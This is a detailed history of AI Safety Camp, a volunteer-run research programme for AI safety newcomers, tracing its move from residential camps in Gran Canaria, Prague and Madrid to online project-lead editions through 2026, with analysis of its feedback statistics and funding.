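# How AI Safety Camp changed from residential camps to online editions led by project proposers, 2018 to 2026

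## What AI Safety Camp is and what has varied between its editions

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme in which newcomers to AI safety form small teams and try a research project. Volunteers founded it and held the first edition in April 2018, as a ten-day camp in Gran Canaria. The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, with participants working part-time from home. Between those editions, the organisers changed nearly everything about how the programme runs, but newcomers still join it to make a first attempt at AI safety work in a team, over a fixed period.

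Applicants to the eleventh edition (AISC11) started in November 2025 by reading project proposals. The camp's homepage, AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, listed 27 of them, and applicants could choose among them or fill in one generic application for all. The person behind each proposal, the project lead, then had until 21 December to pick a team. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the teams met weekly until 19 April, and everyone was expected to work 10 hours a week at times the team arranged for itself. Final presentations followed, probably at an online conference. Some teams continue after the official end, though the organisers advise people not to promise that at the start.

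The projects vary widely. AI Safety Camp's call for team members for the same edition included a project by Adrians Skapars on "probes", simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour, and on when they fail. Joel Christoph wanted to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, assuming that regulators cannot see everything. Another lead, Dr Waku, was recruiting people to make short YouTube videos about the risk of losing control of AI, a project that involved little or no research. In its list of outputs from the previous edition, AI Safety Camp reported that teams had produced published papers and community resources, and that some had won grants for follow-up work.

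The EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page describes the camp as serving "students and early-career researchers" who want to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or damage from which humanity never recovers. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how money and careers can do the most good.) The *AI Safety Camp* page on LessWrong, a related discussion site, emphasizes mixed skills and collaboration on an open problem. Not all participants are young or academic. Erik Leklem, who commented on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for a planned twelfth edition, was on an AISC11 team while moving out of a US government career in national security and AI governance.

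### Why newcomers need a way in

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm as they become more capable. Much of the work is technical, such as working out what happens inside a model, testing whether it deceives its users, or finding training methods that give it the aims its developers intended (usually called alignment). Other researchers work on law and policy. Researchers in the field disagree about how hard the problem is, and the camp takes no position. Its homepage describes views ranging from "aligning an AI with any one human seems not too hard" to the belief that nobody can make fully autonomous AI safe, so nobody should build it.

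A field this unsettled is hard to enter alone. Beginners cannot easily tell which questions are worth three months, and the people who could advise them are few and busy. LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in London, assigns an experienced supervisor to each team of three or four participants for 13 weeks. This serves the participants well but takes up much of the supervisor's time, and the shortage of expert time was one reason the founders of AI Safety Camp gave for starting it. Equipment can also be a barrier. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, useful work often requires cutting-edge models, which are too expensive for many researchers outside industry to run.

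Demand for places continues. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term research jobs in AI safety, then compared the public project lists of four training programmes, including AI Safety Camp. The camp also turns people away. For the 2025 edition, 418 people applied to join a team and 156 joined one.

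### The five choices

Five choices define the format of an edition. The most visible is where people work. Participants in a residential camp live and work together in one place for the main research period, while a virtual edition takes place entirely online.

Editions have also varied in length and intensity. The early camps relied on a research sprint, a short stretch of full-time work, after some weeks of part-time online preparation. AISC11 had no sprint. Its 14 project weeks at 10 hours each come to 140 hours per person, while ten days of camp at eight to ten hours a day come to 80 to 100, before counting the preparation. Total effort may therefore have changed less than the length of an edition did, but participants went from doing the work all at once, with nothing else to attend to, to fitting it around a job or a degree.

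The other choices are who proposes a project's topic, who decides which people work on it, and who guides them once they have begun. A group of participants can do all of this itself, which gives beginners a lot of freedom, but they do not yet know what a good question looks like. A mentor can help. The camp uses "mentor" to mean an established researcher who advises a team without being a full working member of it. In one edition, mentors also proposed their teams' topics.

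A project lead proposes a project, chooses its team and works in it. Until the 2025 edition, the camp's documents used the term "research lead". Leads need less research experience than university supervisors. In its invitation to lead projects in 2026, AI Safety Camp counted one year of a PhD, or a previous AI Safety Camp, as enough. Leads and team members must each spend at least 10 hours a week on the camp. In its 2023 call for leads, AI Safety Camp also described a team coordinator, either the lead or someone else, who schedules meetings and checks on the progress of tasks.

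### The editions from 2018 to 2026

The dates and places below come from the organisers' records. For the first five editions, the entries on topics, teams and guidance are partly inferred. The feedback forms for those editions had ratings for "topic generation" and "team formation", which suggests that participants did both. The organisers first noted a different arrangement at AISC6. Ratings for mentors begin with AISC4.

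| Edition | Dates | Place | Length and intensity | Who proposed topics | Who chose team members | Who guided the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 Apr 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | Ten-day sprint after preparation phase | Participants | Participants, once admitted | The team |
| AISC2 | 4–14 Oct 2018 | Louti, near Prague | Ten-day sprint after preparation phase | Participants | Participants, once admitted | The team |
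| AISC3 | 26 Apr–5 May 2019 | Madrid | Ten-day sprint after preparation phase | Participants | Participants, once admitted | The team |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online, instead of Toronto | Ten days after preparation phase | Participants | Participants, once admitted | The team, with feedback from mentors |
| AISC5 | 23 Jan–30 May 2021 | Online | About four months | Participants | Participants, once admitted | The team, with feedback from mentors |
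| AISC6 | 15 Jan–5 Jun 2022 | Online | Nearly five months | Mentors | Selection after interviews | The team, with a mentor's advice |
| AISC7 | 9–18 Oct 2022 | Louti, near Prague | Ten days | Not recorded | Invitation only | Not recorded |
| AISC8 | 4 Jan–18 Jun 2023 | Online | Up to five and a half months | Project leads | Project leads | Project leads |
| AISC9 | 13 Jan–25 Apr 2024 | Online | Over three months | Project leads | Project leads | Project leads |
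| AISC10 | 11 Jan–20 Apr 2025 | Online | Over three months | Project leads | Project leads | Project leads |
| AISC11 | 10 Jan–19 Apr 2026, then presentations | Online | Over three months, 10 hours a week | Project leads | Project leads | Project leads |

AI Safety Camp changed in stages from a residential camp to remote teams under project leads. In January 2020 the organisers were still advertising a camp in Toronto. They moved it online that May but kept most of the format, so AISC4 still lasted ten days and had a preparation phase. The camp expanded to several months a year later, with AISC5.

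The move to topics from mentors was a separate change, made in January 2022 after two online editions. In October 2022 the organisers held a camp in person again, having moved online in 2020. This edition, AISC7, took place at Louti, where AISC2 had met four years earlier, but it was much smaller. The organisers accepted 12 people by invitation, of whom 11 came and one worked remotely. They recorded three "spaces" where other editions have teams.

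AI Safety Camp first had project leads at AISC8 in 2023, nearly three years after its first virtual edition. It ran three virtual editions without them, so moving online did not by itself produce the present format. The two changes may still be connected, since someone with a project idea can recruit from anywhere if nobody has to travel, but this is an inference from the order of events. The organisers' reasons for each change need to be examined separately.

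### The organisers' statistics document

Most of the available figures about the camp come from a public document in which AI Safety Camp keeps statistics on AISC1 to AISC10. For most editions, it lists the dates, the organisers' names, the numbers of applicants, participants and teams, the money received and spent, and average scores from feedback forms. The document is unusually open for a small programme, but the organisers compiled it themselves, apparently a bit at a time, and parts of it are unfinished.

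The organisers left the actual running costs of AISC7 blank, noting that nobody filled them in at the time, and sent out no feedback form for that edition. The document has no entry for AISC11. The costs and feedback scores listed for AISC10 are identical to those for AISC9. According to a note in the document, some fields still await the forms and outputs, so these figures are almost certainly left over from copying the AISC9 entry rather than results for 2025. The applicant and team counts for AISC10 differ from those for AISC9 and look genuine.

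The organisers also changed how they counted participants between editions. For AISC8 they counted 65 team members, excluding 14 leads and 38 external collaborators. For AISC9 they stopped counting external collaborators separately, so part of the growth between those two editions may come from the change in method. The document also wrongly gives the rise from 49 people accepted for AISC6 to 81 for AISC8 as 11 instead of 32. The total of about 134 teams over ten editions adds up only if the three "spaces" of AISC7 count as teams.

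Other accounts by the same organisers do not always agree with the document. It gives 16 teams for AISC8, but AI Safety Camp reported 14 in a September 2023 round-up of that edition's research. For AISC9 it gives 122 team members and 24 admitted leads, a total of 146, while the organiser Linda Linsefors counted 159 participants in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. AISC8 supposedly began on 4 January 2023, but the EA Forum lists an announcement of the 2023 virtual edition dated 6 January, so the earlier date may mark the start of recruitment rather than research.

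The document is still reliable enough to show where and when an edition took place, and whether it had about 25 participants or about 150. It is less reliable for small differences between editions, particularly in the feedback scores, because the organisers reworded several of the questions over the years and not everyone answered.

### The funders

Three funders come up repeatedly in the camp's history, because a residential camp needs money for beds and food, and any edition needs it to pay stipends to participants or salaries to organisers. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool money from many donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which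 went bankrupt in November 2022.

According to the EA Forum page, the Future Fund had given the camp $290,000 by July 2022. Effective Altruism Funds had given $180,000 by then, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $130,000. The Future Fund, which had given nearly half of that $600,000, ceased to exist within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was still supporting the camp in early 2026, when it offered to match donations towards a twelfth edition.

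## The 2018 plan and the first camp in Gran Canaria

In autumn 2017, Linda Linsefors wanted to work on AI safety but had nobody to do it with. She had a PhD in theoretical physics and a job in Sweden building network analysis tools, and she had been studying AI and AI safety online for about a year. In November she went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London to look for collaborators. She wanted a solution that would also help other people in her position, which she and Remmelt Ellen called a "multiplayer solution" in AI Safety Camp's June 2018 retrospective. After trying out ideas on people in the corridors, she had a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to come and do research together.

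The other organisers joined more or less by chance. Tom McGrath, a maths PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an office hour of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. Linsefors met Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, while couchsurfing, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist with a master's in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first call. The core team formed within a week.

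Ellen and Linsefors thought the team worked well because everyone had volunteered without being asked, and because they decided quickly what to do next and who would do it. McGrath was about to begin an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and Kristoffersson had done contract work there. But none of the five was an established AI safety researcher, so they would have to get that expertise from outside the team.

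### The February proposal

Kristoffersson posted the plan, *AI Safety Research Camp*, on LessWrong on 2 February 2018. About 20 people would work in teams of three to five on questions in agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, or human values. From April to July they would work online for five to ten hours a week, mostly on their own schedules, with a weekly meeting to share progress. In July or August they would spend two weeks together, working full-time to turn their research into first drafts of papers.

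Participants would propose the topics. Researchers from AI safety organisations, whom the organisers called advisers (later editions called them mentors), would then help turn these into unanswered questions that a team could answer in the time available. The organisers wanted one or two sessions of several hours from advisers at this stage and about the same at the end, when advisers would comment on the drafts much as journal reviewers do.

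The organisers illustrated the plan with an imaginary team interested in interruptibility, the problem of building AI systems that people can safely stop. The members read one another's proposals, decide to work together and plan to test several methods in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. Advisers pick out the best parts of the plan and explain why some of the methods cannot work. When the team needs a new gridworld, an adviser introduces them to an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, who gives them tips. At the camp, the members solve the technical problems they could not solve while working part-time and apart, and they write a paper, which a conference workshop accepts. The advisers spend only a few hours on the team, but they give their advice while the team can still change its plan.

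The organisers wanted teams to meet in person mainly because they thought research was harder to finish than to start. People could explore a question separately and in their own time, but finishing the work would take intensive communication, which is easier face to face. They also expected a fixed two weeks to make the full-time part manageable for people with other commitments, and they expected participants to talk more to people on other teams and make lasting contacts. These were predictions, since the organisers had not yet run a residential or an online camp.

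The organisers limited the advisers' role partly because experts had little time. Informal enquiries suggested that researchers would help at the beginning and end of a project but would be harder to recruit for continuous involvement. The organisers also thought participants would become more independent if they were supervised less closely than PhD students. They wanted the first session with an adviser to happen early because an expert could steer a team towards a workable project, share unpublished information and give a sense of what people in the field found interesting.

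Linsefors's *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, written in January 2025, gives a stronger argument for doing without experts. She said that an experienced mentor speeds things up but cannot be essential, because otherwise nobody could have started the field. She thought that senior researchers in AI safety had less know-how to pass on than those in a mature field like physics, and that it was worth having some junior people try out their own ideas. She added that only the camp's sixth edition had relied on mentors. In 2018, however, the organisers had intended every team to have an adviser from the relevant area, even if the adviser did little.

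The organisers thought a poor choice of topic was one of the main ways the plan could fail. A good project had to let a team make progress quickly, be close to existing work, and be easy to divide among several people. The organisers admitted that this "biases project selection towards incremental research". They accepted the bias because they also wanted to train researchers, who could take more risks later. They thought the "future work" sections of safety papers contained plenty of interesting questions that would fit. One suggestion was to compare several approaches to a problem from DeepMind's paper on safety gridworlds.

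This seems a reasonable trade-off for a training programme, but it made the plan depend most on advisers in the first weeks, when newcomers were still choosing their topics.

### How the pilot became the full camp

The organisers wanted to test the format on a small group before the main camp, which they originally planned to hold in July 2018 in Berlin or the UK. Maia Pasek, who died before the camp began, suggested Las Palmas in Gran Canaria as an alternative. The organisers decided to hold a small pilot there in April because the island was cheap and attractive and they had collaborators there. One of these collaborators, Karol Kubicki, did most of the work on the venue. Greg Colbourn, who was planning a co-working hub in the UK called the EA Hotel, made a cancellable booking for an apartment that slept 12.

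By AI Safety Camp's account, 32 people then applied, and most of the applications were good. The organisers booked an entire hostel and ran the full edition in April, which left them three months less to plan. Ellen and Linsefors thought the time pressure made them concentrate on what mattered. It also led to serious mistakes, such as rushing out documents and spending too little time comparing venues. The organisers recorded the lessons in a 14-page internal document.

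They also went without the pilot, so they first tried the format on the full group. The edition was shorter than proposed, with ten days together instead of two weeks and about six weeks of online preparation instead of three months. At the planned five to ten hours a week, that comes to 30 to 60 hours of preparation per person, less than half of what they had proposed.

### Interviews, topics and teams

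The organisers invited every applicant to an interview call and accepted 25. They wanted people who already thought AI safety was important and who hoped to develop their research skills or find collaborators. They saw winning over researchers from neighbouring fields as a different project that would not mix well with this one. They stressed that the camp was not a summer school and would have no teachers. Participants had to know enough to do research together, but not everyone needed research experience, since team members could fill in one another's gaps.

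The accepted applicants then listed the topics they wanted to work on, and the organisers arranged a series of calls to form teams around the most popular ones, which produced five teams. This must have been hurried, because applications closed on 12 February and the camp opened on 12 April. With six weeks of preparation before the camp, only two or three weeks were left for interviews and team formation, unless the organisers began interviewing before the deadline.

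During the preparation phase, the teams worked over Slack and on calls, and some members met in person. This preparation was meant to avoid the need to study papers at the camp, but each team decided how to use the time. Some divided up a reading list. Others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. At least two of them already had links to the organisers. Krakovna had commented on the February proposal, and McGrath was due to work with Evans during the internship in Oxford.

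The organisers' records differ slightly on how many people took part. According to the retrospective, 25 people were accepted and four of them could not come, which leaves 21. The statistics document lists 31 applicants, 27 accepted and 20 participants. The organisers have not explained the difference, but it may come from how they counted themselves, since Linsefors, McGrath and Kubicki all did research in teams as well as helping to run the camp. Either way, the camp was about the size planned for July in the proposal.

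### The ten-day programme

The teams had this programme in Las Palmas:

| Day | Programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival, opening ceremony |
| 2 | Team research |
| 3 | Team research |
| 4 | Presentations of research ideas, half a day off |
| 5 | Team debugging, research ducking in pairs, team research |
| 6 | Hamming circles with members of other teams, team research, research ducking in pairs |
| 7 | Day off |
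| 8 | Team research |
| 9 | Team research, a participant's presentation on AlphaZero, career circle |
| 10 | Team research, final presentations, closing ceremony |
| 11 | Feedback form, departure |

The organisers divided this into three arcs, covering days 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 11, with time off between arcs on days 4 and 7. The workload rose gradually and then fell, which the organisers hoped would let teams work intensively without burning out.

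Most of the unfamiliar names in the table refer to support sessions, which were meant to help teams that were stuck. In research ducking, one person explains a problem aloud to another in the hope of spotting the mistake, as programmers sometimes do with a rubber duck. A Hamming circle is a small group whose members take turns getting help with their most important problem. It is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were.

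A few participants found these sessions surprisingly useful. But the sessions took place during daylight hours on days 5 and 6, and Ellen and Linsefors concluded that they had kept teams from doing research. They recommended that future camps make Hamming circles and research ducking optional and hold them in the evening. Their concern makes sense, since only days 2, 3 and 8 consisted entirely of team research, and another four days included some. At eight to ten hours a day, those seven days would give at most 56 to 70 hours, compared with 80 to 100 over ten full days.

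Some of the camp's activities came from the participants. They announced morning yoga, beach walks, mountain hikes and dinners out on a blackboard in the dining room, and one of them gave the presentation on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Ellen and Linsefors strongly recommended leaving room for participants to do this at research events, so that they could make up for anything the organisers had missed.

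Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann were there to help with personal problems or trouble within a team. Both had experience at workshops run by the Centre for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning and decision-making. They had only a handful of one-to-one conversations because everyone got on so well, though some participants liked having someone outside their team to complain to. Wissemann also managed supplies. In a comment under the retrospective, one of its authors praised the participants' commitment to their research and willingness to wash the dishes.

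### Accepting people before they had a team

Ellen and Linsefors named two parts of the format they most wanted to improve. The first was how people joined teams. The organisers had accepted applicants on condition that they found a team, so someone could pass the interview without knowing whether there would be a project to join.

The organisers did not see an obvious fix. They could accept people first and then form teams, or form teams first and accept whoever fitted. They could also settle the topics and then decide who would work on each, or form the teams and let them pick topics. Each order has a drawback. Choosing people first may leave the organisers with good applicants who share no interests, while choosing topics first may force them to turn away good applicants who want to work on something else. At the first camp they dealt with this by "trying to do everything at the same time",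 which they thought had worked okay but could be smoother and easier to follow.

By 2025 Linsefors was less satisfied with it. She wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that the process had been hard to coordinate and "kind of a mess", and that it sometimes put people together who wanted the same thing only superficially. For instance, two people who both choose human values as a topic may have quite different projects in mind. She was describing the first five editions together, but Gran Canaria was the only one of them she had helped to organise, so she was probably thinking at least partly of that camp. Participants' feedback in 2018 also suggests that forming teams was more of a problem than finding ideas, since they rated topic generation 4.17 and team formation 3.39, apparently out of 5.

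Team size was a smaller problem. A team of five working on irrationality split into two groups because one of its topics seemed too small for that many people. Ellen and Linsefors suggested limiting future teams to four people, down from the proposal's maximum of five.

### Finding advisers before there were topics

The second fault was that many of the senior researchers approached as advisers were slow to answer emails, presumably because they were busy. This made it hard for the organisers to decide when to write. If they waited until teams had chosen their topics, answers might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, they would contact many people who did not specialise in those topics.

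In February the organisers had planned to provide expert feedback for every team, but they never worked out a strategy for this, which they put down to lack of time. They found some possible advisers and left the teams to approach them, so only some teams got comments from well-known researchers on their proposals. This was a serious gap because the organisers had counted on early expert advice to keep beginners away from questions they could not answer.

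In June 2018 Ellen and Linsefors expected the next camp to do better because its organisers were starting earlier. More time would certainly have helped with slow replies, but it would not have removed the dilemma. Under this format the topics did not exist until after the organisers had admitted the participants, so nobody could look for specialists in them before then. The late topics also caused the first fault, since people had to wait for them to find out which team they would be on.

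The organisers did not make that connection in 2018 and still expected participants to come up with the ideas. They dealt with both problems by settling the topics before recruiting teams, first with mentors in 2022 and then with project leads in 2023.

### Early results

In *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organisers had set three targets for the July camp. By the end of the camp, three out of five teams should have initial results and a draft paper that the advisers found promising. Within six months, the wider research community should consider at least three draft papers promising. Within a year, at least three participants should have found funding or a research job in AI safety or strategy. As the April camp grew, the organisers came to apply the last two targets to it as well.

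By June, according to AI Safety Camp, one team had received funding from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, to continue its work on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited ability to reason. Another had written a blog post about its work on gridworlds and was preparing to add its code to DeepMind's public collection. A team called Safe AF was writing a paper. At least two participants had changed their career plans in favour of AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated to do research or more confident about it.

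Ellen and Linsefors thought it was too soon to judge the target for papers, but counted the target for funding and jobs as met within a month of the camp. Christiano's grant to a single team may have been enough to meet it. It is also hard to know how much the camp contributed, because many participants were already junior researchers or had already decided to work on AI safety, and some might have found funding without it.

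The two organisers did not revisit their target of three promising drafts by the end of the camp. The camp almost certainly missed it, since only one paper was in preparation several weeks later. This is not surprising, because the teams had less than half the preparation the organisers had assumed when setting the target.

Safe AF eventually published its paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Linsefors wrote it with three co-authors. They studied what happens when an AI system learns by trial and error in a world that reacts to its habits, as human drivers may react to self-driving cars. The organisers have recorded no other published paper from the first camp, though unpublished drafts may exist. The conference took place more than three years after the camp, so even the most successful project needed far more time than the ten-day sprint allowed.

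The camp cost €11,572, less than its four donors had given. Most of the original organisers were exhausted by the end and did not intend to run another one soon. Some participants and the Czech effective altruism association took over, and the association received the unspent money for a second camp near Prague that October.

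## Prague 2018 and Madrid 2019: the residential format repeated and adjusted

The second camp took place from 4 to 14 October 2018 at Louti, a retreat in the countryside near Prague. It had mostly new organisers: Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Jirí Nadvorník, Kristina Nemcova and Jessica Cooper. Anne Wissemann, who had supported participants in Gran Canaria, joined them, and Remmelt Ellen stayed on as an adviser. AI Safety Camp lists Cooper as a member of the first camp's gridworld team. Linda Linsefors, who had started AI Safety Camp, came to Prague as a team member.

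The new organisers kept the basic plan. AI Safety Camp announced seven weeks of online preparation in groups of three to five, a week more than the first camp had, followed by ten days of intensive work together. Participants still proposed the topics, and the organisers still accepted applicants before they had a team. But a team could now aim for a research paper, a long blog post or a code repository, whereas the goal in the original proposal was draft papers.

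The organisers also had more time. They announced the camp on 11 June, according to the LessWrong page on AI Safety Camp, and preparation must have begun in mid-August. That left about nine weeks for applications, interviews and team formation, compared with about four for the first camp. They needed the extra time because the camp had grown. AI Safety Camp recorded 57 applicants, up from 31. The organisers interviewed 44 of them and accepted 37. Twenty-seven people attended, in ten teams instead of five.

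### A proposal to let experts lead

One commenter under the announcement suggested a different format, in a discussion that had begun with a question about who was paying. The commenter liked the idea of research camps but wanted public research funds to cover them, arguing that effective altruists should pay for such research only if they had evidence that it did better than existing academic work. If the community wanted reliable people to start projects, the commenter suggested, it could hold an open call and let experts propose them. These experts would form teams within universities, and each would employ junior researchers and guide them systematically, as happens in medical research.

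An organiser, apparently Ellen, had already replied that public grants would take more time to get than donations from effective altruists, because AI alignment was hard to explain to public grant-makers and the camp had no academic institution behind it. The organiser added that effective altruist donors had tens of millions of dollars set aside for alignment research and too few people to give it to. After the commenter proposed the open call, someone else defended funding risky projects outside the mainstream and doubted that academia was ready to take AI safety seriously.

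Nobody answered the proposal directly. The closest anyone came was to say that the discussion had drifted from the camp's purpose, which was to "help new researchers level up". The distinction is fair, since an expert hiring for a funded project will want people who can already do the work, but it leaves open whether beginners would learn more on a project designed by someone with experience.

The project-lead format used since 2023 resembles half of this proposal, although the leads need not be experts and do not employ their team members. The organisers tried several other arrangements in the intervening four and a half years, and the resemblance is not evidence that they took the idea from the thread.

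### The Prague feedback

Of the 27 participants, 21 filled in a feedback form, which AI Safety Camp has published with the written answers. They rated most items from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application process | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 4.57 |
| Likely to recommend the camp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4.71 |
| Well informed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 4.43 |
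| Preparation phase | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Dividing people into teams | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.62 |
| Topic generation | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3.19 |
| Team selection and formation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3.95 |
| Research sprint | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4.48 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 4.86 |
| Accommodation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 4.67 |
| Food | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 4.62 |
| Camp as a whole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 4.76 |
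| Own team | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4.43 |
| Other participants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.43 |

Two more questions used a scale on which 3 was the best answer. Ten people thought the preparation was too light, nine thought it was about right and two thought it was too intense, for an average of 2.57. Fourteen were happy with the amount of socialising, four wanted more and three wanted less.

The participants liked the camp very much, and nearly all their low scores were for the weeks before they met. They liked the interviews, describing them as friendly and informative, though one thought the conversation was too unstructured for the organisers to compare candidates easily. Another suspected that a work test or a standard form would show applicants' skills better than an interview.

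The score for team formation rose from 3.39 in Gran Canaria to 3.95, which suggests that the new organisers had made some progress on the problem Ellen and Linsefors most wanted to fix. But the score for topic generation fell by almost a point, from 4.17 to 3.19. Only about 20 people replied each time, so small differences mean little, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. One possible cause is that the organisers needed topics for twice as many teams, from a group only about a third larger.

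### Topics without questions

Participants proposed topics in shared documents, discussed them on video calls and voted. Several found the process hard to follow. The organisers sometimes announced calls at short notice, and information was spread across emails, Slack messages and documents. One person described a poor atmosphere on the calls because nobody knew each other yet. Another thought the vote had left out some of the more important topics.

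The most detailed complaint was that people were voting on areas of research rather than questions. The participant who made it had avoided a couple of groups because their aims were unclear, and recommended requiring each group to write down a research question before anyone joined. A team with a clear question can discard reading that does not help to answer it, and can see sooner whether it is attempting too much. A second participant similarly suggested making topic proposals deeper and more concrete before people voted on them. The announcement had promised "tightly-defined research projects", so the organisers seem to have agreed with this in principle without having a way to enforce it.

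Some teams also had no member who particularly wanted their topic. One participant advised the organisers to avoid teams in which no member had proposed the project. Another wrote that their team was made up of people whose preferences had not fitted anywhere else, and that working together without a common interest was very difficult. Some people wanted to swap places after the teams had formed, and one participant proposed using an algorithm to prevent this, though it would not have given the leftover people a project they cared about.

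Most participants wanted larger teams than the camp provided. It had 27 people in ten teams, an average of under three per team. Of the 20 participants who named an ideal size, 14 chose four, five chose three, and one chose three and a half. These answers agreed with the advice from Gran Canaria to have no more than four. The eight teams in the camp's list of outputs had between two and five members, some of whom were also organisers.

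The organisers probably did not plan for such small teams. If they put all 37 accepted applicants into the ten teams, the average would have been nearly four before any losses. The written answers include several cases of teams losing members. In one team, one person never arrived and another lost interest. Another participant praised a teammate who had kept working hard after they "effectively lost half our team". One participant wanted teams of four so that the project could survive somebody leaving.

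### Seven weeks at a distance

The lack of anyone to keep the work going made the shortage of clear questions worse. One participant wrote that their team had little motivation after it formed, and that it was unclear who should address this. They thought they would have felt more responsible if they had been more involved in forming the team. In other teams, members had trouble coordinating because they were travelling, moving house or busy.

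Participants suggested remedies such as check-ins every two weeks, small compulsory deliverables, calls at regular times or an organiser sitting in on a team's meeting. One proposed that most teams choose a project manager or leader. Others suggested letting people regroup after a few weeks, once they knew whether they liked their topic.

Not all participants wanted more supervision. One enjoyed feeling independent of the organisers. Another, whose team might have benefited from more follow-up, guessed from the other teams that it would be a poor use of the organisers' time. That is a reasonable worry with ten teams and six volunteers. Choosing a leader within each team would have taken much less of the organisers' time.

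Help from senior researchers was as uneven as at the first camp. One team received detailed comments from three advisers, while another would have liked tips on whom to contact. One participant said the interview had led them to expect more support from senior people than they got. AI strategy was especially difficult because few people could advise on it.

One participant also found it hard to do maths over the internet, another found it hard to work over Skype, and neither knew how to fix this. In February 2018 the founders had assumed that teams could explore a question apart and would mainly need to meet to finish, but for the Prague teams the exploring went badly. One participant reversed the founders' argument, writing that being in the same place had been vital for "getting on the same page" but was not needed for the work that followed, except perhaps in programming projects. This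 was one person's opinion, but it fits the low scores for preparation and suggests that the remote weeks needed more structure than anyone had planned.

### How long the ten days stayed useful

At Louti, the teams again alternated research with presentations, days off and social activities. The programme included a puzzle hunt, one-to-one meetings and a night of research. Some teams had the most productive week they could remember. One wrote that the best moment of the camp was proving their theorem, and another hugged when their visualisation of a neural network finally appeared.

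The organisers asked whether participants had noticed diminishing returns, and after how many days. The 17 answers varied widely. Seven people reported little or no decline, and three of them said they had become more productive during the camp. Two said they slumped around the middle and then recovered. The other eight described some decline, starting after two days in one case and only towards the end in others. One of these eight wanted to leave after a week.

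It is hard to choose a better length from these replies, partly because some people gave reasons unrelated to the number of days, such as illness, hot bedrooms or a roommate who screamed at night. The programme could also disrupt work. One participant had two very productive days, gave a first presentation and then felt finished, and their productivity "completely tanked". Others found the deadlines useful and thought the free days kept them going. The replies give more support for protecting sleep and rest than for any particular number of days.

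### Madrid

In its report on Gran Canaria, AI Safety Camp expected to hold the edition after Prague around March 2019 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where researchers could stay for free. It took place in Madrid instead, from 26 April to 5 May. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $25,000 grant to Heidecke for the camp that spring. The organisers recorded a similar amount, €21,980, as income for Madrid, so the grant probably paid for most or all of the camp.

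The camp stayed about the same size. The organisers interviewed 45 of 69 applicants and accepted 40 people, of whom 28 came and formed nine teams. Of the eight organisers, Ellen, Heidecke and Nemcova had also helped with Prague. The others were Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Brandon Perry and Tomáš Gavenčiak, and at least four of them had been on Prague teams.

The new organisers had been through the Prague preparation themselves, and they probably fixed what had annoyed them or their teammates the previous autumn. The score for the preparation phase rose from 3.33 in Prague to 3.85 in Madrid, topic generation from 3.19 to 3.92, and team formation from 3.95 to 4.27. Participants also felt slightly better informed. Topic generation still scored a little lower than it had in Gran Canaria.

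It is unclear whether the organisers got the intensity of preparation right, because they changed the question between the two camps. The best answer was 3 out of 5 in Prague and 5 out of 5 in Madrid. To compare the two, the organisers seem to have multiplied the Prague average by five thirds, which gives 4.28, and so they recorded a slight fall to 4.15 in Madrid. This conversion is wrong because answers of "too intense" and "too light" cancelled each other out in the Prague average. If each Prague answer instead starts at 5 and loses two points for every step away from 3, the Prague average is about 3.8, and Madrid looks better. The same mistake made satisfaction with socialising appear to collapse.

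The research sprint's score, however, fell from 4.48 to 4.23, and people's rating of their own team fell from 4.43 to 4.12. In a later note, the organisers called Madrid "probably our least well-organised edition" but gave no reasons. Since the preparation scores rose while the sprint scores fell, the trouble was more likely at the camp itself than in the weeks before it.

One possible reason is that too many people were both organising and participating. Seven of those accepted as participants were also organisers, so if all seven came, they made up a quarter of the camp. Kulveit had tried something similar in Prague, but other things kept him busy during the retreat, according to a comment in the list of outputs. Former participants knew the format well and were willing to run the camp, but they also wanted to do research, and they could not easily do both during ten full-time days. If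 the seven organisers also filled in the feedback form, some of Madrid's scores came from people rating a camp they had helped run.

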